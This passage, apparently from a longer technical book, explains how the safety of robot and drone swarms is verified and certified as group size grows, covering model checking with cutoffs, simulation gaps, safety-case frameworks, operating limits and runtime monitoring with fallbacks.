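A system of two trains has 8 states, one of 40 trains has 23 trillion, and each added train more than doubles the number. Computer scientists call this state explosion. It slows the original checking method, which Clarke, Emerson and Sistla described in *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, because the method's running time grows in proportion to the size of the state graph. Newer checkers store the states in compressed form, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio's could handle 60 trains in 22 minutes but could not finish 80 within an hour.

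The checker handles only one number of agents, n, at a time, and n has no upper limit, so even a faster computer could not check every case.

### Treating the number of agents as unknown

In parameterised verification, the engineer describes one agent as a template and checks whether a property holds however many copies the system contains. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, showed that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every template and property.

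Roughly, this is because simple agents can act together as a computer's memory, and more agents provide more memory. Deciding whether a group of some size will ever do a particular thing can then amount to deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Methods that work for particular kinds of design are still possible.

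Many of these methods look for a cutoff, a group size such that a property proved for all groups up to it holds for every larger group. The easiest case is a group whose members do not affect one another. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, each robot runs along its own track and must stop in a target zone, using its own slightly faulty sensor. Whether one robot stops in the zone does not depend on the others, so checking one robot is enough for that property, while a property that relates two robots requires checking two.

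The trains affect one another because they share the tunnel and the light, but their cutoff is only two, so checking the two-train system proves the property for any number of trains. The checker examined that system's 8 states in less than a tenth of a second.

If two trains in a larger group ever met in the tunnel, there would be a first time it happened. We could then delete all the other trains from the record up to that moment. Each time one of them passed through the tunnel, the light turned red and then green again, so deleting its passage would leave the light as it was. The remaining record would be a possible history for two trains on their own, ending with both in the tunnel. But the checker has already established that no such history exists.

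Kouvaros and Lomuscio turn this into a general condition that a program can test with a single agent. Whenever that agent is ready to take an action that involves the shared environment, the environment must be ready too. Each such action must also be possible in only one state of the environment. Together, these requirements ensure that the environment returns to its starting state before a different agent can use it. The cutoff is then two or the number of agents mentioned in the property, whichever is larger. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gives cutoff procedures for three classes of system, which differ in how the agents interact.

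Some designs have no cutoff. In one of Kouvaros and Lomuscio's examples, an agent can complete a cycle only after another agent has entered a state with no exit. This is like a drone that can fly only by permanently draining another drone's battery. With n drones, a single drone can make at most n − 1 flights. Each added drone therefore allows behaviour that no smaller group could produce, so checking groups up to a fixed size never covers all larger groups.

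### A shared channel of fixed capacity

A small change to the trains invalidates the proof. Suppose every train reports its position once a second over a shared radio channel, which carries five reports a second and loses the rest. The light still turns red when a train enters the tunnel, but it now turns green again after any second in which no report arrives from inside.

With up to five trains, every report arrives and the system is safe. With six, one report is lost, and it may be the one from the train in the tunnel. If so, the light turns green and a second train goes in.

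A proof for two trains would still be correct, and so would checks of three, four and five, but the step of deleting the other trains fails. Suppose we take the record of the collision among six trains and delete one that was not involved. Even if that train never went near the tunnel, it used airtime. Without it, the remaining five send five reports, all of them arrive, and the collision can't happen.

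The changed system has its own cutoff at six trains, and the property fails for every group of that size or larger. An engineer who includes the channel's capacity in the model can discover this by checking six trains. In the earlier contention example, where 62 agents fill the channel, the engineer would have to check 63, which is around the size where the checker began to run out of time. An engineer who leaves the channel out will get a proof that is valid for any number of trains in the model but wrong about the real trains.

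### Counting agents instead of tracking them

A model checker normally treats "train 1 waiting, train 2 away" and "train 1 away, train 2 waiting" as different states. Counter abstraction records only how many trains are in each place, which is often enough because the trains are identical. The number of waiting trains can be anything from 0 to n when the light is green and from 0 to n − 1 when it is red, so there are 2n + 1 states. For 40 trains, this reduces the number of states from 23 trillion to 81.

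The counts still grow with n, so *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) uses a coarser version. Its program tracks individually only the robots that the property mentions. For the rest, it records which states have at least one robot. For the trains, this record has at most seven forms, however many trains there are, because each of the three places is either empty or occupied and they can't all be empty.

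However, the coarse record does not show whether a robot that leaves a state was the last one there, so the checker has to consider both possibilities. Some of the histories it considers could never happen, such as one where a train leaves the tunnel and turns the light green while another is still inside. If a property holds in the coarse model, it holds in every larger group, but a failure there may be a false alarm.

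When that happens, the program looks for a cutoff by trying groups of increasing size. It stops if it finds a group that can do everything the coarse model can, provided that extra robots could never block a step that all the robots must take together. The search may never end, since some swarms have no cutoff.

### A swarm rule that fails at every size

Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested their method on the alpha algorithm, a rule for keeping robots within radio range of one another. A robot with enough neighbours in range drives straight on. If it loses them, it turns round and drives back. When it finds them again, it turns left or right at random and carries on. They checked whether any robot could lose contact permanently.

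Earlier work had shown that the rule can fail with three robots. It might still have worked in larger swarms, because staying together could be an emergent behaviour that needs more members. The program found a cutoff of three, so the rule fails for every swarm of three or more robots. In the failure, two robots set off east and a third sets off west. The third loses contact and turns round, but it follows the other two at the same speed and never catches up.

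The result for "every swarm" applies only to robots that move on a grid of 25 squares whose opposite edges join up, where any number of robots can share a square and they need not avoid collisions. Adding robots raises the density as well as N, so the result does not cover a large swarm spread over a large area. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say their conditions fit only a small fraction of possible swarms, and that the method cannot handle collision avoidance because it needs a finite environment.

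Letting the size of the space vary can make safety undecidable. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) proves this for robots that move round a ring of unknown size, each at its own pace. Safety becomes decidable for one class of algorithms, or if all the robots move in step.

### Faults

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* gave some of the alpha robots faults, such as driving in the wrong direction or failing to detect a neighbour. This time the robots started in contact, with at least one heading in each direction, so the result does not conflict with the earlier one. When one robot in four was faulty, the healthy robots always regained contact, whatever the size of the swarm, but when one in three was faulty, the swarm could split and never regroup.

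Bjerknes and Winfield, by contrast, expected their swarm to become less reliable as it grew. Their swarm followed a different rule, but the two results can both be right for a more general reason: the proof takes the share of faulty robots as given, whereas in Bjerknes and Winfield's calculation it rises with the size of the swarm. Anyone relying on the proof would need separate evidence that this share stays at or below one in four.

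### Random behaviour

Many swarm rules involve chance. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), Lomuscio and Pirovano write that they know of no cutoff results for swarms with such rules. Their program uses a coarse model of the kind described above. It can prove or disprove that the probability of an event stays below a limit for every group size, but it may also return no answer.

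In one test, robots drive along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have sensors that can be wrong by up to two units in either direction, with all five readings equally likely. These robots stop when they read 20 or more and signal the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, each robot with a sensor has a 20% chance of reading 20 and signalling too early. With seven such robots, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^7, or 79%.

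The program likewise computed a worst-case probability of a bad stop that rose with the number of sensors. In the coarse model, this probability was 100% for an unlimited number. A proof for any number of robots cannot give a useful guarantee here, so an approval would have to limit how many robots may give the signal or require several to agree.

### Learned controllers

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, extended the approach in 2024 to agents that use a neural network. In their test, a colony needs guarding. An agent loses some health when it guards and regains some when it rests, and all agents lose health if none of them guards. The agents use copies of one network with eight hidden neurons, which determines from an agent's health whether it volunteers to guard.

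The program proved that at least two agents can survive for three, four or five steps if the colony has three or more members, but not if it has two. Few trials could establish such a minimum group size. However, the result only means that some sequence of choices keeps two agents alive. The stronger property, that two survive whatever the agents choose, failed after a single step because all the volunteers may decide to rest.

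Agents in this framework can respond to which actions the group took but not to how many agents took each one. That suits the guarding game, where one guard is enough, but would not suit a radio channel, where whether a message arrives depends on the number of senders.

The table shows how large the models were in these studies.

| Model | What the program examined | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tunnel | 2 trains, 8 states | under 0.1 seconds |
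| Alpha algorithm | 3 robots, 177,243 states | 9 minutes to find the cutoff, then 15 seconds |
| Alpha algorithm | 7 robots | not finished |
| Robots with noisy sensors | 7 robots with sensors, 15.7 million states | 16 minutes |
| Learned guards, five steps | 3 agents | 133 seconds |
| Learned guards, four steps | 6 agents | not finished in an hour |

Six copies of the network that decides whether to guard were already too many to check directly, and that network is tiny compared with those that robots use to interpret camera images. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) describes the formal foundations for systems that combine learning with logical rules as still limited when several agents are involved. There has been progress in other directions, such as verifying systems that agents join and leave during operation, as drones do when their batteries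 run down (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*).

### From the model to the machines

Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots. A proof can add evidence that no number of trials could, but it certifies only the model, so somebody still has to show that the machines behave as the model does.

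Tools can help with the software part of that work. In *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, O'Halloran, Tudor and Simmonds (2019) verified the software designs of individual vehicles, including autonomous boats, against their specifications, then combined the specifications to verify the swarm. The swarm proof is therefore based on the designs that engineers use instead of a simplified robot on a grid.

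*Compositional Design, Implementation, and Verification of Swarms* (Furbach, Clorius and colleagues, 2026) extends verification to the program code. In its example, a transport vehicle in a warehouse requests a part, a forklift delivers it, and a door may close between requests. Engineers write one protocol for the whole group, and a tool works out what each role has to do and checks that each machine's code conforms. The method guarantees that all the machines will eventually agree on which events count, however many forklifts are added. The paper also shows how to join separately designed protocols, such as the warehouse's and a car factory's, without rewriting the code for every machine.

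The guarantee depends on every message eventually reaching every machine. It applies to the machines' records, which can be easier to correct than what is on the warehouse floor. If two forklifts answer the same request, all the machines will ignore the second delivery in their records, but an extra part will still be at the pick-up point. The second forklift's software has to detect and handle the extra part.

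Timing is harder to prove. Kouvaros and Lomuscio leave "at the next step" out of their logical language because it could be used to count the agents, which would make the problem undecidable. They can therefore prove that something never happens or that it eventually does, but not that a swarm stops within two seconds of an order.

Even when a proof counts steps, a step may not be a fixed length of time. Lomuscio and Pirovano proved that a foraging swarm of any size has at most a 90% chance of bringing home its first item of food in fewer than ten steps. But robots in their model mostly act one at a time, so ten robots that each make one move use ten steps. A real swarm of a hundred robots would get through ten steps much faster than a single robot, and the 90% limit does not indicate how many seconds it would need.

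A proof at least makes its assumptions explicit, and engineers can test some of them with a single agent. For example, they can use one train to check whether trains stop at a red light, or one robot to measure how far its sensor can be wrong. Assumptions about anything the agents share need a larger test. To check whether the report from the tunnel always arrives, engineers have to load the channel with as much traffic as the full group would send, though radios on a bench can generate most of it.

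## Simulation, trials and safety cases

Radios on a bench can reproduce the message traffic of a hundred drones, but they can't reproduce crowding in the air or an overloaded operator. If no proof covers the real machines and full-size trials are too expensive to repeat, developers have to combine simulations of the full group with trials of a smaller one. The safety case has to show how the results of both support a claim about the full group.

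### Simulating many group sizes

Tests of group behaviour on hardware are costly, slow and hard to reproduce at scale, as *Pogosim* (2025) explains in introducing a simulator for small laboratory robots. In a simulation, developers can change the number of robots by editing one line. *Bugs with Features* (2025), for example, reports that larger simulated swarms of locust-like robots took longer to line up and ended up less well aligned than smaller ones.

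Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones*, simulated drones that fly to random points on the edge of a square area and avoid one another without a central controller. They ran 100 ten-minute simulations at each group size, up to 5,000 drones, and enlarged the area to keep the density constant. The drones' average progress towards their destinations hardly changed with group size, but 5,000 drones had about 270 times as many "collisions" (two drones coming within 3 metres of each other) as 100 drones did.

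Neither obvious extrapolation would have predicted that figure. If close approaches rose in proportion to the number of drones, there would be 50 times as many, and if in proportion to the number of pairs, about 2,500 times as many. The rate of close approaches per drone was more than five times as high in the larger group, even though traffic flowed just as well.

The researchers also flew 100 real drones in two layers over a circular field 250 metres across. Average progress in the logs of 97 drones was 3.57 metres per second, compared with 3.52 in a simulation with the same settings. No drones collided or came within 1.5 metres of each other, but a few times two came within 3 metres. Balázs and colleagues advise anyone who repeats the flight to set a wider avoidance distance.

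The close match in average speed is good evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary traffic at this size. It is much weaker evidence about close approaches, which are rare and may depend on an unlucky combination of wind, positioning error and delay. The worrying result for 5,000 drones concerns close approaches, so the flight did little to confirm or refute it.

Engineers can also simulate failures that would be dangerous or expensive to stage. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* reports simulations in which all 65 robots lost communication at once for half a second, one second or 30 seconds, with 50 runs for each duration. Repeating this with 65 real robots would take 150 trials.

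### What a simulator may leave out

Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, says this gap is part of the reason why faults turn up in the field after extensive simulation, and why some simulated faults are unlikely to occur there. Comparing a simulator with a small trial can reveal part of the gap. But if the simulator omits an effect that is negligible with ten robots and serious with a hundred, a ten-robot trial won't reveal the omission.

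Many swarm simulators do not model radio and assume that every robot within a certain distance receives every message. *BotNet* (Selden, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) joins a swarm simulator to a detailed simulator of a low-power radio network, in which the radios must agree on a schedule before they can exchange data. Setting up the network took 188 time steps on average with 10 agents and 2,485 with 50. With more than 100 agents, the network never formed.

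To simulate up to 2,500 agents, the researchers had to switch off the detailed network simulation and keep only a model of signal strength, in which all agents could send and receive at once. The simulation therefore left out contention at the sizes where it would matter most. The failure to form a network applies to one protocol and one scheduling rule, and other radios might do better. But a report that gave only 2,500 as the largest simulated group would mislead readers about which effects the researchers had tested at that size.

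Selden and colleagues also had agents arrange themselves in a line. Each agent fits a line through its own position and those of the neighbours it receives messages from, then moves towards that line. When messages went missing, the group sometimes split into several lines. Each agent stops once it reaches its own estimated line, so a split group would pass a test that only checked whether all the agents had stopped.

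A simulator can also omit part of the robot. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) describes real robots with a built-in protection layer that the simulator lacked. The layer made them slow down and turn away, or stop further apart than simulated robots did. This made no significant difference in two missions where robots seldom met, and it seems to have helped in a third. Robots in a denser group would meet more often, so an omission that did no harm in a small trial could change the result.

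Some checks on simulators are partly circular. *Adaptive Application Behaviour for Robot Swarms using Mixed-Criticality* (2023) compared a simulation with real robots, but used the simulator's own radio model to decide which messages to discard on the real robots. The results were very similar, as the researchers expected given the shared radio model. The comparison tested how the robots moved and responded to lost messages, but could not show whether the simulator dropped a realistic number of them. Logistical difficulties prevented the researchers from repeating even this partial check for their later, larger experiments.

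Other checks are sound but use few robots. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* repeated six of its real-robot experiments in simulation, using the same set-ups, before relying on simulated results for 65 robots. The matched examples had 8 or 12 robots, so the 65-robot swarm was more than five times as large as any of them.

The choice of test environment also matters. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) describes control software trained with four simulated robots and tested with 2, 8 and 16. The developers chose a roomy test environment, partly to limit congestion. That is reasonable for a study of navigation, but a certifier would want to know how the robots behave in the most crowded place where they will work.

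One precaution is to test the design in a second simulator. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, examined 1,021 pieces of control software that researchers had already tried on real robots. Other simulation models predicted real performance more accurately than the one used to design the software, probably because software can become too closely fitted to the model that produced it. A second simulator helps with scale only if it includes what the first one omitted. For example, if both assume perfect radio, their predictions could agree and both be wrong.

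Occasional large trials are still valuable. *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (Rubenstein, Cornejo and Nagpal, 2014) describes a 1,024-robot experiment at Harvard that used a shape-forming program designed to tolerate errors by individual robots. The Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm* reports that traffic jams and imprecise positioning are common in such a swarm. It quotes Nagpal as saying that "a simulation can only go so far", and reports her view that the real robots had helped the team learn to recognise and prevent failures that occur at large scale.

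### AERoS

Much of the guidance on building a safety case is written for a single machine. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers how an autonomous system interacts with others, but does not explicitly cover the additional safety questions that arise when several collaborate.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage process for swarms, adapted from guidance on machine learning. The documents from each stage fill in a template argument, a diagram that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The six completed arguments form the safety case. The example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets in a public cloakroom, at events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

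In stage 1, developers define what the safety case covers. They start from a hazard analysis, which might identify robots blocking a critical path, and describe the building, the robots and the behaviour they expect from the swarm. The robots have cameras and laser distance sensors, and learn about nearby robots over Bluetooth. The user chooses how many robots to deploy and their maximum speed. The developers then write safety requirements for the whole swarm and argue why these requirements cover the intended use.

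In stage 2, developers turn these requirements into measurable ones for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst case. A safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom's requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a simulation of their 4 by 4 metre laboratory arena. The exception was a rule that people must carry devices that tell the robots where they are. The review and the simulation support an argument that the requirements are adequate.

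The requirements don't all change with scale in the same way, as a few examples show.

| Requirement | 10 robots | 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery area | none allowed | up to 9 allowed |
| Fewer than 10 approaches within 2 metres of a person in 1,000 seconds, for the whole swarm | 0.9 per robot | 0.09 per robot |
| Fewer than 5 robots asking trained staff for help at once | 4 in 10 | 4 in 100 |
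| Each trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots | at least 1 person | at least 5 people |
| At most 4 robots and boxes per square metre | 2.5 m² for the robots alone | 25 m² for the robots alone |

A limit on the swarm's total number of approaches to people allows each robot fewer approaches as the swarm grows. A percentage limit allows a larger number of robots, so nine stationary robots could block a doorway and still meet the requirement. Developers who set a percentage for a small swarm therefore need to check what it would permit in a large one.

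Abeywickrama and colleagues list swarm size among the measures relevant to human safety. None of their example requirements sets a maximum directly, but some imply one. With three trained staff on duty, the monitoring rule allows 60 robots. The density rule allows 64 robots and boxes in the laboratory arena, but 6,400 in a hall with a hundred times the area. The thresholds are only examples the researchers considered realistic, so a certifier would still need evidence that one person can monitor 20 robots.

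Stage 3 covers the data that tests must provide. Simulations must include floors that slope by up to 20 degrees, and developers must repeat them with radio faults and in several environments. A box counts as delivered only if all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone. Developers also decide what each robot can know, for example by limiting its communication range to 5 metres. The argument for this stage is that the planned tests represent real use. None of the examples requires tests with different numbers of robots, although such a rule would be easy to add and help a certifier.

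In stage 4, developers design the rules that each robot follows and test whether the swarm does its job. They might write the rules by hand, model them on animal behaviour or evolve them with a program. They record how the design meets each requirement. To limit collisions, they could reduce the robots' speed or give each one a camera that detects obstacles. The record and the test results support the argument for this design.

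Stage 5 is verification, and the best method depends on the requirement. A faulty wheel involves physics that is hard to model formally, so simulation or a physical trial suits it better. For the limit on stationary robots, developers can use a formal model to calculate how long robots are likely to stay still. They log the result for each requirement as evidence that the swarm meets it.

In stage 6, developers put the software on the real robots and write down how they expect reality to differ from the tests. They then try the swarm in realistic conditions, such as a controlled storage area where it cannot obstruct emergency services, and make sure they can shut down every robot at once. The results support the final argument that the swarm remains safe when deployed. If a test at any stage reveals a problem, developers can return to an earlier stage.

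AERoS can produce a maximum group size only if developers include one in stage 2 and gather evidence for it in the later stages. In 2023, a worked example of the whole process was still future work.

### Five robots in a cloakroom

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested part of the cloakroom system. In an arena 3.7 metres square, five robots searched for three carriers (platforms for transporting items) and took them to a delivery area. Robots could not enter a red zone at the fire exit, and at most one at a time could be in the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots were allowed to be stationary outside the delivery area, which for five robots means none.

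The researchers ran 1,000 low-fidelity simulations, ten high-fidelity simulations and five trials with real robots. Each run lasted 200 seconds. The low-fidelity simulator simplified the physics and assumed that robots always recognised objects correctly. The high-fidelity simulator included friction, collisions and more realistic noise, and used the same code as the real robots.

They also built a formal model that counts how many robots are searching, picking up a carrier, dropping one off or avoiding an obstacle. They set its probabilities from the simulation data, then checked about 55 properties with a model checker.

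Robots entered the red zone in both simulators and in the real trials. In the formal model based on low-fidelity data, the first violation came 11 seconds into the run. This agreement is not very surprising, because the robots wandered at random and had no signal marking the exit. The formal model also relied on the simulations, so it was not an independent check. Still, the finding justifies paying for a fix, such as a Bluetooth beacon at the exit that robots are programmed to avoid.

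The methods gave different durations for the violations. A robot was in the red zone for 14 of the 200 seconds in the model based on low-fidelity data, for an average of 46 seconds in the high-fidelity runs, and for 73 seconds in the real trials. More than one robot was in the amber zone for 11 seconds in the high-fidelity runs and 44 seconds in the real trials.

The amber figures may not be comparable. A robot in the red zone was supposed to count as in the amber zone too, but in the high-fidelity results the two amber categories add up to 42 seconds, less than the 46 seconds for the red zone. The real measurements also had gaps, because the cameras could lose sight of a robot under a carrier, once for nearly 23 seconds.

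Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the difference between the high-fidelity simulation and reality to the robots' random movement and to small inaccuracies that build up during a run. Averaging over many runs should shrink chance differences but would not remove a systematic error in the simulator. Ten simulated runs and five real ones were too few to tell these apart, and the researchers considered it too expensive to run enough physical trials.

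There is less evidence for the rule about stationary robots. The researchers found violations in the low-fidelity data but collected physical evidence only for the fire exit. The low-fidelity robots also spent more time avoiding obstacles than searching for carriers or moving them, which could eventually prevent the swarm from making progress.

That happened with only about 0.6 robots and carriers per square metre. The AERoS example requires the swarm to work at densities up to 4 per square metre, nearly seven times higher. Engineers could put 50 robots into the formal model, but its probability of having to avoid an obstacle would still come from runs with five. They would need to simulate the larger swarm and then test at least some of those simulations on hardware. Farrell and colleagues list a similar open problem for teams of humans and robots, which is how to extend this combination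 of methods beyond narrowly defined tasks.

### Other ways to find hazards

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020), the source of the ten-question checklist mentioned earlier, applies it to 100 imaginary "bubblebots", small floating robots that light up to show pollution in a harbour. Hunt and Hauert say emergent behaviour could cause physical harm if the robots all gathered in one place and damaged boats, so the software must prevent dense clusters. To let users step in, they plan to broadcast a message that stops the robots and sends them to a collection point.

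The checklist asks developers questions but doesn't give a maximum swarm size, and Hunt and Hauert's answers would be much the same for 50 bubblebots as for 500. A developer could find a maximum by following up an answer with measurements, such as how many bubblebots can press against a moored boat before they damage it, or how many can receive the stop message within a minute. For safety-critical pollutants, Hunt and Hauert want formal verification or thorough testing in simulation and reality, and suggest that the approval process could draw on the one for medicines.

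*A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, in the Australian Army Journal, addresses growth more directly. It concerns teams of soldiers, drones and ground robots, and identifies three problems that get worse with scale: judging acceptable risk, delays in human decisions, and keeping communication organised. The framework has five parts:

- Agency: decide whether the swarm acts as one unit with a single goal or as several agents with their own goals.
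- Goals: make them specific, measurable and timed, and monitor whether the team achieves them.
- Information: identify what is critical to safety, and how to check it in the time available.
- Communication: decide who needs to communicate with whom, and how to manage it.
- Interdependencies: map which agents rely on one another, and monitor the points where one failure would affect many.

None of these steps gives a maximum number of agents, but some could lead to one. For example, if a soldier must check every safety-critical report, the time per check and the interval between a vehicle's reports limit the number of vehicles, as in the fan-out formula. The framework's advice on goals needs more caution, because a swarm can be achieving its goal while its members come dangerously close to one another. According to the framework, a swarm acting as one unit simplifies the commander's job because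 it has only one goal to monitor.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day Norwegian course that certifies drone operators. The course includes a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Operators manage up to three drones and alternate between assigning the drones' tasks and handling launches, landings and batteries.

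The analysis treats safety as a control problem, so it covers dangerous or missing orders as well as broken parts. The researchers first defined the losses and hazards to avoid, then mapped who or what controls each part of the system. Next they looked for unsafe control actions, using nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication and predictability. For example, after two operators swap roles, each might expect the other to recall a drone with a low battery. Finally, they worked out how such actions could lead to losses and what changes to the design or training would prevent them.

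Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when changing roles. They were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritise and whether a task would continue. Stensrud and colleagues recommend clearer displays of task status and authority, along with training in more varied scenarios. They warn that simulators lack some of the stress and time pressure of real flights, so good coordination in the simulator may not carry over.

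This method also leaves the maximum group size open, and the certificate applies to the operators. Even with no more than three drones, alerts sometimes overwhelmed the operators, causing them to miss cues or respond late. Repeating the exercises with more drones, and recording how many alerts the operators receive and miss, could show how large a group they can safely handle.

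## Operating limits

If exercises show that one operator handles eight drones comfortably but starts to miss alerts with twelve, an authority could set an operating limit of eight. The certificate would then not cover an operator who launches a ninth drone, even if the flight goes well.

Developers also quote numbers that can be mistaken for operating limits. A performance target, such as 200 parcels an hour, is a result they hope for, and the certificate stays in force if they miss it. A design capacity, such as the 690 drones quoted for Swarmer's software, is the largest group they built the software to run, and an authority that copied it into a certificate would be approving what the developers intended the software to do. A warning threshold is set short of the limit so that software can alert someone while there is still time to act.

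### A sample certificate

For example, a company might survey a quarry with identical drones that take off from four pads and whose radios interfere with one another across most of the site. Each drone would use 1.6% of the channel, as in the earlier contention example. A certificate for the group might contain these limits.

| Quantity | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in the air | 40 | Each pad takes one landing every 30 seconds, and each drone keeps five minutes of spare battery |
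| Density | 10 drones over any one hectare | The highest density in flight trials |
| Message load | 50% of the channel | Leaves room for urgent orders and repeated messages |
| Drones per operator | 20 | Each drone needs 90 seconds of help an hour, so 20 keep an operator busy half the time |
| Shared services | No launch unless satellite navigation and the backup radio both work | Every drone depends on them |
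| Wind | 8 metres per second at flying height | The strongest wind in which the drones can hold position |

If the certificate contained only the first limit, it would allow all of these flights:

- The 40 drones gather over one hectare to film a rockfall, at four times the density anyone has tested.
- A software update doubles the message rate, and 40 drones within range of one another need 128% of the channel.
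- One of the two operators goes home ill. The other now has 60 minutes of requests to deal with every hour, and the queue grows.
- A lorry blocks two of the pads. The drones need ten minutes to land and have battery for five.

A cap of 40 drones would also forbid some safe flights. With six pads and three operators, 60 drones spread over a larger site could stay within all the other limits. The cap comes from the number of pads, the landing time and the spare battery, so it is only right while those stay the same.

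The message limit is more robust because it covers extra drones, more frequent messages and longer messages. Clark and colleagues' formula for effective swarm size could serve as a similar limit, since it combines the number of vehicles with their speed, sensor range, losses and area. The message limit is harder to check, however, because someone has to measure the channel in flight, whereas an inspector can count drones on the ground.

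A certificate also has to fix the vehicle types and the software version, which no numerical limit covers.

### Enforcing a limit

Software can enforce some limits before launch. If a swarm is limited to 40 drones, the control computer could refuse to start the motors of a 41st. Such a check is cheap and hard for operators to ignore, but it doesn't cover conditions that change after take-off.

Procedures cover more limits than software does, because a crew can check the weather, the staffing and the pads. But they depend on people who may be tired or under pressure to go ahead. At Docklands, for example, the software displayed the wind speed but did not enforce the limit.

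The remaining option is a monitor that runs during the flight and triggers a fallback, a simple action intended to make the group safe. It has to act before the group reaches the limit, and how early depends on the group's size. Suppose the wind over the quarry can strengthen by 0.4 metres per second each minute. Ignoring the flight back, ten drones can land on the four pads in a minute and a half, so the monitor need not recall them until the wind reaches 7.4 metres per second. Forty drones need five minutes, so the monitor has to recall them at 6 metres per second, and a threshold that worked in trials with ten drones would be too late.

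Engineers call designs built around such monitors runtime assurance. A simple monitor and a simple backup controller run alongside the main control software, which may be too complicated to verify, perhaps because it learned its behaviour from data. When the drone is about to cross a limit, the monitor hands control to the backup, which might stop the drone or land it. Engineers then only have to show that the monitor reacts in time and that the backup is safe in every situation where it may take over. Such a design could enforce the box Will Roper offered to draw around his drones.

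For a single drone, switching to a backup is a good way to avoid verifying the complicated part. In a group, the situations the backup must handle include the positions of all the other drones, some of which may be switching to their own backups at the same time.

### Monitoring the whole group

A drone can measure some of the relevant quantities itself, such as the distance to its neighbours and how much of the time the radio channel is busy, but not the total number of drones flying or the number of requests waiting for an operator. A central monitor can track both, but it usually receives drone data by radio, so it may lose information just as the channel fills.

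In the contention example, when radios transmitted without checking the channel, about 75% of messages survived with ten drones and 14% with 62. If the monitor counted the drones it had heard from in the last tenth of a second, it would get almost the same number for both groups, seven or eight in the group of ten and eight or nine in the group of 62.

Counting over a longer period misses fewer drones. If losses are independent, the monitor would receive messages from about 48 of the 62 drones in one second and 61 in three seconds, but the longer count would be up to three seconds old. A more cautious design would count every drone that took off as flying until the monitor confirms its landing, and would treat silence as a possible fault.

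Group averages can also hide local crowding. Forty drones over 20 hectares average two per hectare, even if 15 of them are over the same hectare. A monitor for the density limit therefore needs to track the highest local density.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, take monitoring further. They assume that an autonomous system and its surroundings will both change after certification, so they propose an architecture in which the system can recertify itself as this happens, with a way to verify that it does so correctly.

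In the quarry, such a system could respond to the blocked pads by lowering its limit from 40 drones to 20. "Self-certification" is a little misleading if certification means an authority's decision, because the authority would have approved the rule for calculating the limit and the drones would apply it. That division of work seems reasonable, and better than a fixed cap that takes no account of the lorry.

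Lowering the limit is harder in a swarm without a central controller. Some drones may not know about the blocked pads, so they would calculate a different limit from the others. Even if every drone calculated a limit of 20, they would still have to agree on which 20 should land. If the limit is being lowered because of a problem with the communication channel, they may have trouble agreeing at all.

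### When hundreds fall back at once

Hovering is a sensible fallback for one drone that has lost contact with its operator, since it gives the radio time to recover. Suppose every drone in a quarry loses contact, hovers for three minutes, and then has two minutes of spare battery in which to land. The quarry's four pads can take 16 landings in that time. A group of ten can all land, but in a group of 40, 24 drones run out of battery before a pad is free.

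Landing on the spot avoids the queue but requires clear ground under every drone. If the drones fly in layers, the upper ones may land on top of the lower ones. Over a road or a crowd, landing may be worse than flying on. Stopping causes similar problems for ground vehicles, as the Waymo backlog showed.

Some remedies are simple. Engineers can give each drone its own landing place and take-off delay, so that the drones don't need to coordinate by radio during an emergency. If each drone occupies a square 3 metres across, 100 of them fit in a field 30 metres by 30 metres. A quarry can easily keep such a field clear, but a delivery company in a suburb would find it much harder. The certificate would have to require the field as well as the drones.

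Developers also have to decide whether one drone's alarm should make the whole group land. Suppose each monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 flying hours. A group of ten then has one every 100 hours, and a group of 100 has one every ten. If every alarm lands the whole group, the larger group makes 100 times as many individual emergency landings, because it has ten times as many alarms and each one lands ten times as many drones. In a large enough group, these landings could be more dangerous than the faults they are meant to guard against.

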